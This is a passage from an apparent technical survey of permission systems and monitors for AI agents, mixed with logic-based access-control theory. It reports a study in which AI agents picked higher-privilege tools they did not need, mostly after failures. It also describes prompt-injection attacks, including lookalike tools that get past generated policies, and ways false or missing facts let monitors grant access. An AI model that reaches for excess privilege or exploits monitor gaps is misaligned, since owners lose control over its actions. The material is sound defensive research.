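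Zhu and colleagues also tested language models on the solver's task, using requests for ten real applications such as Gmail and Slack. Proprietary models scored 70 to 83% on choosing the minimal permissions, and open models scored 20 to 34%. The solver also found six existing connections between assistants and outside services that held more permissions than they needed.

Other systems have a language model translate the request into rules. Conseca, described in *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), gives a model the user's request, some trusted context and the tools' documentation. The model writes a policy for that task, and an ordinary program enforces it. If the program refuses an action, it returns the reason so the agent can try something else. Text the agent reads later does not enter the policy, but the policy can still be wrong if the model mistranslated the request.

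For some tasks, it becomes clear which tools the agent needs only as it works. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email says. At first the agent needs only to find that email. In it, the colleague asks the agent to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary on Slack, which requires more tools. An attacker's message arrives by the same route and may also ask for more tools, so the system has to widen the policy for the colleague's request but not for the attacker's.

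In Progent, a language model writes an initial policy and proposes changes as results come in. A solver compares the calls allowed by the old and new policies. If the new policy allows nothing that the old one refused, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval from a person or a preset rule. The set of permitted calls can therefore never grow without approval, even if an injected instruction has misled the model that writes the policy. The comparison does not check whether the initial policy was narrow enough.

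Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, and from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that handle email, banking and travel. These tests imitated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically, so the reductions came from the generated policies and not from the approval step. On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues also allowed non-sensitive reading tools for every task, which deliberately left some permissions that tasks did not need. Only 6% of the proposed changes on AgentDojo were expansions, and when a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded.

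In PAuth, a system by Sharma and colleagues, the user signs the text of the task, and each service that will act on it uses its own language model to translate that text into a short program. Ordinary code then extracts from the program the exact call the service should expect. Suppose the task is to pay a quarter of a Citi card balance from a Chase account. If Citi reports a balance of $1,200, Chase accepts a payment of $300 to Citi and asks the user about any other amount or recipient. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent cannot invent one. The translating model receives only the task and the tools' specifications, which keeps injected text away from it. The drawback is that every service involved sees the whole text of the user's task.

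*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) limits an agent's access to tools without written rules for each task. Before deployment, it examines the agent and runs it to find out which tools it actually has. During a task, low-risk tools stay available, and a high-risk tool becomes available only when the agent proposes to use it. A language model then reads a short summary of the task's progress and approves or rejects the call. Because the summary draws on tool outputs, injected text could still influence the decision indirectly.

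Betser and colleagues also measured something close to excess permission, the share of available tools that the agent used. On AgentDojo, agents used about 25% of the available tools overall but 100% of the high-risk ones, so the roughly three quarters that were excess were all low-risk. The 100% figure follows largely from the design, because an agent has to propose a high-risk tool before getting access to it.

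| System | Source of the task's permissions | What the system enforces | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniScope, by Zhu and colleagues | A solver working from the agent's plan, with the user's approval | No call runs outside the approved permissions | Unwanted calls under an approved permission |
| Conseca, in *Contextual Agent Security* | A language model reading the request and trusted context | Every action has to satisfy the generated policy | A policy that is too broad |
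| Progent, by Shi and colleagues | A language model, with a solver checking each change | Permissions never grow without approval | A broad initial policy, or a careless approval |
| PAuth, by Sharma and colleagues | A language model at each service, reading the signed task | Arguments have to match the translated task, or the user decides | A faulty translation |
| AgenTRIM, by Betser and colleagues | The agent's own proposals, which a language model judges | No high-risk call runs without the judge's approval | A mistaken judgment |

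### When the translation is wrong

A translation error that leaves a condition out of a definite clause can only add permissions, while one that adds a condition can only remove them. A wrong name or number can do both, because the rule then refuses the intended call and permits a different one.

Sharma and colleagues argue that translation errors in PAuth will nearly always cause refusals. If the model writes the wrong account number, the legitimate payment fails, and an attacker would gain only if the wrong number happened to be the attacker's. The argument is convincing for wrong values but less so for missing conditions. One of their test tasks tells the agent to buy the cheapest item if it costs less than $80. If the translation omitted the price limit, the bank would accept a payment for a $90 item, and an agent could make that payment through an ordinary mistake.

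They found no such errors in their tests. PAuth accepted all 100 fully specified tasks and stopped all 634 calls that departed from them, including calls that skipped a condition. Two of the researchers also read the extracted rules for every task and found nothing missing or unnecessary. The main runs used GPT-4.1, and three other models made no mistakes on the subsets they received. But Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks suited the method, because most were unambiguous and contained all the necessary details.

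When the requests were worded less precisely, PAuth accepted only 71 of the 100 tasks without asking the user. One original request was to invite a new colleague to Slack and "add her to the necessary channels". No translation could determine which channels these were, so the set N did not yet exist. The refined version named the colleague and two channels.

Progent's results on ASB show that generated policies can also grant too much. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate tools and seemed relevant to the task. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell the two apart without knowing beforehand which tools to trust. Hand-written rules that included this knowledge stopped every attack. But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes hand-written policies as error-prone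 too, and Progent's guarantees hold only if the policies are correct and complete.

### What agents do with permissions they do not need

Excess permission would matter less if agents reliably ignored it. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, using 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. Each scenario had three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, and any of the six could complete the task alone. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool was sufficient, so an agent never needed a higher-privilege one.

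An agent had up to five turns. When it called a lower-privilege tool, the simulation returned a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent could retry, try another lower-privilege tool, or switch to a higher-privilege one. Yang and colleagues counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying every lower-privilege one.

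Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Failures made a large difference even for the models with low rates. GPT-5.2 chose a more powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 more after trying one lower-privilege tool and in another 35 after trying two. Over 90% of its over-privileged choices came after a failure.

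Some of this behaviour may be reasonable outside the simulation. An agent that has lost its connection to two similar tools might sensibly guess that the third will fail too. The reviewers also discarded scenarios where it was unclear which tool had more privilege, so the results cover only clear cases. But companies' tools fail for ordinary reasons, and if the rules permit both kinds of tool, the monitor will let the agent switch.

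Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. With one such method, Qwen2.5-7B's harmful behaviour on a separate test fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructions to prefer weaker tools helped at first but had less effect after failures. Yang and colleagues then trained models specifically to try all the weaker tools first, which lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%. This is a large improvement, but the model still made over-privileged choices in more than a quarter of the scenarios, and only narrower permissions would have prevented them.

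### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose giving an agent a small baseline of permissions and letting it request more within limits set by its owner. Each extra permission is a lease that expires, and holding it uses up a budget that refills over time. The agent sees how much of the budget each option would use before choosing, and it can return a permission early to save budget.

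The cost per minute depends on how much the permission allows and on what the session already contains. In one example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The system also records whether the session has involved untrusted input, sensitive data, or a way to send data out or change something outside. If a session has k of these three properties, the weights are multiplied by 1/(1 − k/3), which is 1.5 for one property and 3 for two. With all three the cost would be infinite, so the system refuses any request that would combine them. Repeated requests also raise the cost.

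Suppose an agent has read untrusted public issue reports and now has to repair code in a public repository. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units per minute. Write permission adds the outside channel, so the two permissions together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units per minute. Holding both for 20 minutes would use 240 units. In a simulated run, the agent read the code first, obtained write access only when it had a repair ready, and returned both permissions afterwards. It used 93 units and held write access for six minutes.

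The session's recorded properties persist after a permission expires, because the model still has the text it read. If ap1 summarises invoice7, its session contains sensitive data from the ledger and untrusted text from the supplier, so it cannot email anyone outside the company, whatever budget it has left. This stops the supplier's instruction, but it also stops a legitimate email to the auditor unless the owner approves an exception. The ban can be written as a Horn clause without a conclusion, but the prices and budgets require arithmetic that pure Datalog lacks.

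The budget limits how much extra authority an agent can hold over time, even if the agent ignores the prices. An agent that starts with a full budget of 600 units and regains 5 per minute can spend at most 900 units in an hour, enough to hold 15 extra reading permissions throughout. In another simulated run, a hijacked agent requested access to one private repository after another. It obtained eight before the next became too expensive, and it lost all eight when the budget ran out. The limit reduces how much an attacker can reach but does not prevent harm, because an agent can copy a file in seconds. The limit also holds only if every credential the agent can use passes through the system that issues the leases.

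Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration and have not yet tested the proposal on working agents. They suggest comparing agents given no information about privilege, agents told to prefer less of it, agents shown only the prices, and agents shown the prices and held to a budget. An agent might ignore the prices, or it might use so little privilege that it fails to finish the task.

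## What the closed-world default says about a missing permission

Under the closed-world default, the monitor refuses calls whose permission it cannot derive, but the rules alone do not justify this. An engine can prove `may_read(ap1, invoice7)` from the five facts and three rules of the running example, but it cannot prove that ap1 may not read the ledger, because a definite clause never has a negative conclusion. Treating "not proved" as "not permitted" requires a further assumption, which Reiter (1977) named and defined in *On Closed World Data Bases*.

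### Reiter's assumption

One of Reiter's examples is a database of four teachers, three students and four facts about who teaches whom. Teachers a and b teach student B. If someone asks who does not teach B, the natural answer is c and d. Ordinary logic gives no answer, because the database does not contain "c does not teach B", and the absence of "c teaches B" does not prove it. Someone could enter this database's eight negative facts by hand, but in most databases the negative facts would far outnumber the positive ones.

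Reiter's solution is to add them by definition. Write DB for the facts and rules together, and call an atom without variables a ground atom. The added negations are then

```
N(DB) = { not A : A is a ground atom that does not follow from DB }
```

Under the closed-world assumption, the answer to a question is whatever follows from DB and N(DB) together. The open-world assumption leaves out N(DB), so a statement can be true, false or unknown.

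In the running example, N(DB) contains 206 negations, one for each possible statement the engine did not derive. Thirty-four of them concern `may_read`, and the monitor refuses the corresponding calls, including ap1's call to read the ledger.

The monitor does not have to store any of this. Reiter proves that one can answer closed-world questions by looking only for positive statements in DB and taking set differences, as long as DB and N(DB) do not contradict each other. For a single call, the monitor looks for a permission and refuses the call if it finds none.

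New facts can remove the added negations. Suppose the company adds that the ledger is stored in a folder called records, and that finance may read that folder. Then `may_read(ap1, ledger)` follows, and its negation drops out of N(DB). In *Know your exceptions*, Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz (2024) classify the closed-world assumption as one about knowledge, despite its name, because using it means assuming that one already has all the relevant facts. Reiter also states explicitly that it presumes total knowledge of the domain. If nobody knew whether teacher a taught student C, leaving that fact out of the database would be a mistake.

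This makes the assumption much safer for some relations than for others. An agent has a permission only if the company grants it, so the company can make the assumption true of `may_read` by deciding that its rules grant all the permissions there are. It can't do the same for `stored`, because whether a file is in q3 doesn't depend on what the company's index lists.

### Why Horn clauses never contradict it

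Adding hundreds of negations to a database could make it contradict itself. Reiter shows that this happens with a database holding only "p or q". Neither p nor q follows from that database, so N(DB) contains both "not p" and "not q", which together contradict "p or q". The earlier rule that ap1 or ap2 may approve an arriving invoice has the same form. In ordinary logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so every permission would follow too. The open-world reading of the rule avoids the contradiction because it leaves open which agent may approve.

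Definite clauses cannot produce this contradiction, because the facts, the rules and the added negations are all true in the least model. The least model contains exactly the statements that follow from the facts and rules, so it omits every statement whose negation is in N(DB). It is also the only model of the facts, rules and negations together, since any other set of statements would either omit something that follows or include something that N(DB) rules out. Every ground question therefore has a definite yes or no answer.

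Reiter extends the result to Horn clauses without a conclusion, provided the database is consistent to begin with. Removing those clauses then changes no answer, so the earlier clause forbidding an agent to both submit and approve a payment never changes which calls the monitor permits.

Horn form guarantees consistency, but some databases without it also stay consistent. If the company also records p, that ap1 may approve the invoice, then "p or q" causes no contradiction, because the closed-world default adds only "not q". Reiter did not know of an exact description of the databases that remain consistent.

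Rules with negated conditions can lead to the same contradiction. Suppose ap1 may read a memo if the memo is not confidential. In ordinary logic, "p if not q" is equivalent to "p or q", so this rule means "ap1 may read the memo, or the memo is confidential". If neither follows from the database, N(DB) contains the negation of each, which contradicts the rule.

### Negation as failure and local closure

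Negation as failure gives a different result for the memo. The engine looks for a proof that the memo is confidential, finds none, treats "not confidential" as true and grants the permission. Reiter's assumption defines which negative statements one may add to a database, whereas negation as failure is a procedure an engine can use in the middle of a rule.

The procedure also works only if the search ends. With the badly ordered version of the nesting rule, Prolog never establishes that a file is outside the ledger, even when it is outside by Reiter's definition.

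Doing and Wisnesky's *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* (2024) treats the closed-world assumption and negation as failure as the same thing. This is harmless when the rules are definite clauses and the engine always finishes, because both then give the same answer to every ground question. Grant and Minker's survey *Deductive database theories* lists them separately, along with a third treatment, the completed database, which reads each relation's rules as "if and only if".

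Local closure applies the closed-world assumption only to kinds of fact that someone has declared complete, and keeps the open reading for the rest. For example, the company might declare `member` complete because one office maintains the staff list, but leave `stored` open.

The monitor can refuse by default under any of these readings, even if it treats it as unknown whether the company wants ap1 to read the ledger. Halpern and Weissman's *Using First-Order Logic to Reason about Policies* compares the operating system UNIX with Lithium, their own policy language, by asking whether Alice is forbidden to read a file when no facts are given. She is forbidden under UNIX, which treats every action without a permission as forbidden, but not under Lithium, because no prohibition follows. A monitor using either system could still refuse Alice the file, but the refusal would show that a prohibition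 exists only under the UNIX reading.

### Which things exist, and which names are the same

Two other assumptions usually accompany the closed-world assumption. *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (Reiter, 1981) states the first, domain closure, which is that only the individuals in the database exist. The second is the unique names assumption, that different names stand for different things.

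The answer "c and d" in the teacher example depends on both assumptions. If the school had a fifth teacher whom nobody had entered in the database, the list of teachers who do not teach B could be incomplete. If b and c were two names for one person, c would teach B.

The monitor can refuse a single request without assuming that the facts list everything that exists or that different names refer to different things. If ap1 asks for a file that appears nowhere in the facts, no permission follows, so the monitor refuses. The two assumptions matter for general claims, such as "ap1 may read exactly two documents", and for rules that count. Halpern and Weissman give the example of a club that excludes anyone blackballed by at least two people. Similarly, if a payment needs two approvers and the staff list contains Maya under two names, she could approve it alone. Agents that create files and connect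 to new tools make both assumptions harder to maintain.

### Three reasons for the same refusal

Suppose ap1 makes three calls and the monitor refuses all of them. The first is to read a colleague's sick note, and the company forbids agents to read medical records. The second is to add a payment deadline to the shared calendar, and nobody has written a rule about calendars. The third is to read invoice8. The bookkeeper put it in q3 this morning, but the file index does not list it yet.

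Maya should accept the first refusal, ask an administrator to decide about calendars after the second, and get the index corrected after the third. If the monitor returns only "no", neither she nor ap1 can tell which response is right. They cannot work it out from the allow rules either, because all three permissions are absent from the least model. The company could record its ban in a separate relation, `forbidden`, with its own definite clauses, but it cannot express the ban in a rule that concludes `may_read`.

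Some policy languages allow more decisions than yes or no. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft from an industry standards body, has four. Permit and Deny come from rules that apply to the call. NotApplicable means no policy or rule applied, as with the calendar. Indeterminate means the evaluation could not reach a decision, for example because a fact was missing. The draft developed from *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0* (2013), an older standard from the same body.

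In ACAL, a policy's author can mark a fact as required. If the index has no folder for invoice8, the result can then be Indeterminate with a status code for a missing attribute, and the response may list what is needed. The application can add the value and resubmit the request. The draft does not allow the response to list anything the original request already supplied, so the exchange eventually ends. For an agent, the added value should come from the file index, not from the model.

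This mechanism detects an empty record but not an incomplete one. If Maya's staff record has no department, the monitor can detect the omission. If she belongs to both marketing and finance but the record lists only marketing, the monitor evaluates the condition about finance as false. The decision is then NotApplicable, the same as if nobody had written a rule.

An Indeterminate result can be ambiguous. *Canonical Completeness in Lattice-Based Languages for Attribute-Based Access Control* (2017) criticises XACML for using it in two unrelated situations, one an unexpected error and the other arising in normal operation, under a setting that is meant for cases where only one policy applies. The paper describes an alternative that handles a failed check by working out the decision twice, once as if the check had succeeded and once as if it had not, and returning both results.

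If the lookup of Maya's department fails, the result could be a permission or no decision, so finding the missing fact could help her. If the lookup fails in the rule against reading medical records, the result could only be a refusal or no decision, so there is no need to pursue the missing fact. ACAL keeps similar labels during evaluation, recording whether the result could have been Permit, Deny or either, but its final response contains only a plain Indeterminate. The application therefore can't tell from the response whether to keep trying.

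### Merging two departments' policies

The difference between a prohibition and a missing rule matters most when two departments combine their policies. In *Access Control via Belnap Logic*, Bruns and Huth let a policy answer a request with grant, deny, conflict or gap, where gap means that the policy does not cover the request. In one way of combining two policies, if one answers gap, the result is the other's answer, and if one grants and the other denies, the result is a conflict.

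Suppose finance has rules about the ledger and human resources has rules about staff records. The two sets of rules could give the following results for five requests by ap1.

| File requested | Finance | Human resources | Merged with gaps kept | Merged after gaps become denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| invoice7 | grant | gap | grant | conflict |
| training record | gap | grant | grant | conflict |
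| sick note | gap | deny | deny | deny |
| payroll summary | grant | deny | conflict | conflict |
| office floor plan | gap | gap | gap | deny |

If the departments keep their gaps, the merge produces one conflict, over the payroll summary, which is a real disagreement they need to settle. If each department turns its gaps into denials before the merge, two more conflicts appear where nobody disagrees. Settling every conflict in favour of denial would then deny ap1 all five files. Bruns and Huth provide an operator that turns gaps and conflicts into denials, and the company should apply it once, after the merge.

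Definite clauses make that order easy to follow. The departments can put their allow rules into one program, compute its least model, and refuse everything else. The merged program may permit more than the two separate programs combined, because a statement derived by one department's rule can satisfy a condition in the other's. But the merged program cannot reveal disagreements between the departments. Halpern and Weissman describe libraries that merge their policies, where one lets minors borrow adult books and another does not. If each library writes only permissions, the combined set is always consistent, so minors get the books and nobody notices the conflict. If the libraries treat everything unpermitted as forbidden, their policies conflict wherever they differ at all.

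The same problem arises when checking one policy against another. Suppose a hospital wants to verify that it permits whatever federal law permits and forbids whatever federal law forbids. The hospital lets nurses park in Lot A, which no federal rule mentions. If every unmentioned action counts as forbidden, the hospital breaks federal law by letting them park there. Under that default, the check succeeds only if the two policies are practically identical.

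### Closed and open policies

A closed policy refuses every call that lacks a permission, and an open policy permits every call that lacks a prohibition. As Jajodia, Samarati and colleagues (2001), in *Flexible support for multiple access control policies*, observed, existing systems were each built around one specific policy, usually the closed one. Their own framework lets the author choose. Halpern and Weissman describe it as Datalog with negated conditions, in which each action also has a negative version that stands for a prohibition. In the notation used for ap1, the choice comes down to one line:

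```
refuse(A, D) :- asks(A, D), not may_read(A, D).     closed policy
permit(A, D) :- asks(A, D), not forbidden(A, D).    open policy
```

Pure Datalog can express neither line. But under a closed policy, the monitor can compute `may_read` with definite clauses and apply the refusal outside the rules. The rules then contain no negation, and a missing fact cannot create a permission, whereas under an open policy it can remove a prohibition and so let a call through.

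OASIS warns of this danger in its discussion of web servers that treat NotApplicable as Permit. The same web address can be spelled in several ways, for instance with `/../`, which means "go up one folder". A ban on `/ledger/payroll` may therefore fail to match a request for `/ledger/q3/../payroll`, and under an open policy the request succeeds. OASIS considers treating NotApplicable as Permit potentially safe only in a closed environment where every application is guaranteed to use the expected spelling. Elsewhere, the draft requires the program that enforces decisions to deny access unless it receives an explicit Permit. Careless matching can still defeat a closed policy, because a rule that permits every address beginning with `/ledger/q3/` would match the same request and grant it.

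When a call is both permitted and forbidden, Jajodia and colleagues' framework applies an overriding rule, for example that the prohibition wins. Halpern and Weissman object that such rules hide mistakes, since policy writers seldom intend to permit and forbid the same action. In Lithium, permission and prohibition are logical opposites, so a clash is a contradiction that the policy writer can often find before deployment. When a monitor has to decide immediately, refusing the call is still safer, and the company can also report the clash to the policy writer.

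Deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission, distinguishes weak permission, where nothing prohibits an action, from strong permission, where some norm explicitly allows it. An open policy lets an agent act on weak permission, while a closed policy requires strong permission. Halpern and Weissman doubt that policymakers want to forbid everything they have not explicitly permitted. A company can address this doubt under a closed policy by treating a refusal as a decision not to proceed yet, without inferring that the action was prohibited.

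The distinction also affects how people translate ordinary sentences into rules. Halpern and Weissman point out that "only librarians may edit the on-line catalog" could permit librarians to edit it, or could merely forbid everyone else from doing so. "Only finance may read the ledger" has the same ambiguity. If Maya's company writes it as `reads(finance, ledger)`, the rule grants finance access, and only the default keeps others out. If the company meant only to exclude other departments and decide later which finance staff should have access, the monitor is already letting ap1 read invoice7 when nobody meant to permit it.

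## Why missing facts cannot grant access under allow-only rules

Facts are often missing from a monitor's records. For example, a bookkeeper may file an invoice before the index lists it, or a new colleague may start work before anyone enters their department. When all the rules are definite clauses, a missing fact can remove permissions but never add any.

To prove this, take two sets of facts, E and F, where F contains every fact in E and possibly more, and run the same rules on both. At the start, the run from E contains nothing that the run from F lacks. Suppose this is still true after some number of steps. If a rule applies in the run from E, all its conditions are present there, so they are also present in the run from F. The rule then applies in that run too and yields the same conclusion. The run from E therefore contains nothing extra after the next step either, and by induction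 it never does. In symbols, with LM for the least model:

```
if E ⊆ F, then LM(E) ⊆ LM(F)
```

The proof works only if every rule that applies to the smaller set of facts also applies to the larger one. A condition such as "not confidential" would break this step, because the larger set might contain the fact that the file is confidential.

The running example shows the effect of two different gaps.

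| Step | All five facts | Without `stored(invoice7, q3)` | Without `stored(q3, ledger)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `in(q3, ledger)`, `in(invoice7, q3)` | `in(q3, ledger)` | `in(invoice7, q3)` |
| 2 | `in(invoice7, ledger)`, `may_read(ap1, q3)` | `may_read(ap1, q3)` | none |
| 3 | `may_read(ap1, invoice7)` | none | none |

Without `stored(invoice7, q3)`, ap1 can no longer read the invoice but can still read q3. Without `stored(q3, ledger)`, ap1 loses both permissions, even though `stored(invoice7, q3)` is still present, because the invoice is linked to the ledger only through q3. If q3 held another 1,000 invoices, removing this one fact would remove all 1,002 of ap1's permissions.

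### Safe policy languages

*Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages* (Tschantz and Krishnamurthi, 2006) turned this property into a test for any policy language. It treats a policy p as a function from requests to decisions. A request contains whatever facts the system has gathered about the person, the resource, the action and the circumstances. Every decision that does not grant access ranks below every decision that does.

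Requests have a partial order. The notation q ⊑ q′ means that q′ contains all the information in q and possibly more. The order is partial because some requests can't be compared, such as one that gives only Maya's department and one that gives only the file's folder. A language is safe if every policy p in it satisfies this condition:

```
if q ⊑ q′, then p(q) ≤ p(q′)
```

Adding information can therefore turn a refusal into a grant, but it can never undo a grant. For ap1's rules, the supplied facts serve as the request and ⊑ is set inclusion, so the proof above shows that definite clauses form a safe language.

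Tschantz and Krishnamurthi write that undue access is impossible in a safe language "provided that requests tell no lies". In an unsafe language, requests must also tell "the whole truth". Collecting every relevant fact can be slow, and a coding error or an overzealous optimisation may leave some out. With a safe language, the monitor can start with the facts it has and look up others only if it finds no permission. An agent that chooses which certificates to present also gains no extra access by withholding one.

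XACML, the older OASIS standard, fails the test. The proof uses a formalised subset of the language and a policy about access to a log. The policy's first rule denies doctors, its second permits everyone, and the first rule that applies decides. The policy therefore denies a request that includes the role of doctor, but if the role is missing, perhaps because a lookup failed, it permits the same doctor to read the log. The order of the rules makes the second one mean "everyone who is not a doctor", although neither rule contains the word "not". Crampton and Morisset (2014), in *Monotonicity and Completeness in Attribute-Based Access Control*, also classify XACML as not monotonic, and they consider monotonicity particularly important where decisions depend on attributes such as roles. An author can still write a safe policy in this subset of XACML by using only permitting rules, but the language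 does not enforce that.

Lithium, the language by Halpern and Weissman, passes the test even though it allows negated conditions, because it requires a proof of each one. Suppose a university's policy lets faculty assign grades, forbids students to assign them, and lets anyone who is not faculty enrol in courses. A student asks to enrol, and the request doesn't mention whether the student is also faculty. A language that treats unlisted attributes as absent would grant the request immediately, and would make the same grant to a faculty member whose record failed to load. Lithium grants it only because it can prove that the student is not faculty. Anyone who was both would be permitted and forbidden to assign grades, which is a contradiction. Removing facts from the request cannot help an applicant, since fewer premises never prove more. (The ordering leaves out additional facts that contradict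 the policy, for which the decision is an error.)

The drawback is that a reader has to consider the three rules together, as with the two departments' merged rules, because none of them grants the enrolment on its own.

### False facts

The proof also shows how a false fact can grant access. If someone wrongly records `stored(payroll, ledger)`, the direct rule yields `in(payroll, ledger)`, and the reading rule then yields `may_read(ap1, payroll)`. If payroll is a folder containing 300 payslips, the nesting rule extends the mistake to each of them, so ap1 gains 301 permissions.

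This mistake is also harder to notice than a missing fact, because it blocks nobody's work. Forgetting to delete a fact has the same effect. If Maya moves to marketing and `member(maya, finance)` stays in the staff list, that entry is now false, and ap1 can still read the ledger.

### The argument for refusing by default

The full argument for the closed-world default has five premises.

1. The monitor checks every call before it runs.
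2. Every fact supplied to the rules is true at the time of the check.
3. No negated condition lies between a fact and a permission.
4. Every name in the facts and in the call identifies the right thing.
5. Refusing a call does no serious harm.

Given these premises, refusing every call whose permission cannot be derived is safe. Suppose a call runs. By premise 1, the monitor derived a permission for it. By premises 2 and 4, the facts in that derivation are true of the things the call will affect. By premise 3, the permission would still follow if the monitor had every relevant true fact. The monitor therefore permits only what the company's rules would permit with complete information. Every remaining error is a mistaken refusal, which is acceptable by premise 5.

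This kind of safety is relative to the company's rules, so a rule that lets finance open every file can satisfy all five premises. The premises can also be false for ordinary reasons. An agent may be able to send data without going through the monitor, a supplier may provide a false record, or the policy may contain an exception for confidential files.

Premise 5 is the least technical of the five. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi prefer refusals because published data cannot easily be retracted, which is a good reason to be cautious about reading and sending. If the monitor wrongly blocks an email to the auditor, someone can send it an hour later, but nobody can recall a ledger sent to a stranger. But agents also perform tasks in which delay causes the damage.

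### Stopped halfway through a migration

Suppose another agent, ap3, is moving the company's supplier records to a new database table. It creates the table, copies the bank details into it and deletes them from the old one. It then asks to switch the payment program to the new table. The index doesn't list the new table yet, so the monitor can't derive permission for the switch and refuses it. The payment program looks for bank details in a table that no longer has them, and the suppliers go unpaid. The monitor followed its rules on every call, and the only thing wrong with its facts was one missing entry.

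The harm depends partly on the database. According to MySQL's *Statements That Cannot Be Rolled Back*, statements that create, alter or drop tables generally cannot be undone, so if a later step fails, the database cannot reverse the whole sequence. PostgreSQL can apply a set of table changes together or not at all, according to the PostgreSQL wiki's *Transactional DDL in PostgreSQL*. If ap3 worked inside a PostgreSQL transaction and requested the switch before committing, a refusal would leave the old table as it was.

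One refusal can also cause many later failures. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a monitor with formally verified rules, configured to let agents read but not write. In every medical episode without an attack, the monitor blocked the call to register the patient, and most later calls failed because the patient did not exist. Blocking the registration was correct for a read-only setup, but counting the failed calls would greatly overestimate the number of separate problems.

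### Refused permission to revoke a leaked key

Suppose an agent called ap4 watches the company's public code for passwords and keys. It finds an administrator's key to the company's cloud servers and asks to revoke it. A contractor created the key and nobody recorded that the key belongs to the company, so the monitor cannot derive permission and refuses. Until someone corrects the record, any stranger who has copied the key can use it.

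Human organisations can also be slow to revoke exposed credentials. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had put administrative credentials for three cloud accounts in a public repository. The repository went offline soon after the agency learned of it, but the keys worked for another 48 hours, according to a security consultant who had tested them. CISA said it had no indication that anyone had compromised sensitive data. No agent or monitor was involved, so the case illustrates only the danger of delay. Such delay seems to be common, since *Keys on Doormats* (2026) traced credentials exposed on websites and found that the number still active fell by only 10% in the first month.

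Saltzer and Schroeder considered mistaken refusals safe because people would notice them quickly. Noticing a refusal quickly is enough for the auditor's email but not for a leaked key, which someone may use within minutes.

### Making a task all or nothing

One reply to the migration case is to make the task atomic, so that either all of its effects happen or none do. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies an agent's local changes to a separate copy and queues outgoing messages. When the task is ready, the system checks its effects together, then either releases them all or discards them. In 45 workflows designed to break a policy, agents without protection broke it every time. Adaptations of existing defences stopped 14 of the violations before they took effect, and Cordon stopped all 45. However, Cordon can only delay an external effect, and can't roll back an email once it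 has released it.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats effects differently depending on whether they can be undone. When an agent books a trip, for example, the system makes the flight and hotel reservations immediately and cancels them if a later step fails, but holds the confirmation email until everything else has succeeded. In a test on 30 simulated retail tasks, where each call had a 30% chance of a fault, it completed 17 tasks without leaving stray effects. Most alternatives completed 0 to 7%, although one that replays the task from saved checkpoints completed 16 tasks.

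Those faults were mostly technical failures, which may differ from refusals. A second test came closer to a monitor's refusal, because one of the five reasons for cancelling a task was a veto just before completion. Atomix sent none of the 500 emails it should have held back. When the researchers deliberately gave the email tool a label other than irreversible, 300 of the 500 went out. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that no such layer can make two irreversible actions atomic, because the first may succeed and the second fail.

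Undoing a task also requires knowing which of its steps took effect. A tool may make a change and then crash before replying. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, injected such crashes into an agent system. One version prevented every duplicate action but did not check the affected service afterwards, and the outcome was unclear after all 100 crashes. The full version checked the service and could resolve these cases, but it would not mark an action complete without a saved record. When Xu made saving these records fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

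Few current agent systems can undo anything. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory or state and found a rollback mechanism in only 27.

A simpler precaution is to check the whole plan before the first step. Under definite clauses, a permission that can be derived at the start can still be derived later if no fact has been removed, so a plan whose steps only add facts cannot lose a permission halfway through. Migrations usually delete and rename things too, and ap3 cannot name every argument in advance, so the early check reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

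The monitor can also suggest alternatives when it refuses a request. In *SecureClaw* (2026), a refusal includes a reason code and safe next steps, such as drafting a message for confirmation instead of sending it. For ap3, the next step might be to restore the old table or ask an administrator to approve the switch.

### Emergency permissions

Atomic actions do not help ap4, because it has done nothing that needs undoing. The company could instead grant it the emergency permission beforehand:

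```
may_revoke(A, K) :- watches(A, R), public(R), found_in(K, R).
```

An agent that watches a public repository may then revoke any key found there, whoever created it. The fact `found_in` should come from a scanner that recognises the company's working keys, so that an injected instruction cannot supply it. An attacker could then make ap4 revoke a working key only by publishing it, in which case the key should be revoked anyway.

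GitHub (2026) grants a similar permission to everyone. Anyone who finds an exposed GitHub token can submit it without logging in, and GitHub revokes it, records the event and emails the owner. Whoever submits a token already has it and could have used it, which limits the risk of letting anyone revoke it. To limit abuse, GitHub accepts at most 60 requests an hour and 1,000 tokens per request. It cannot reactivate a revoked token, so the owner has to create a new one and repair whatever relied on the old one. The service covers only GitHub's own tokens and would not have revoked CISA's cloud keys. According to GitHub's technical documentation, *Revocation*, the service rejects requests from logged-in callers, so an agent whose tool attaches its login to every request would fail to revoke anything.

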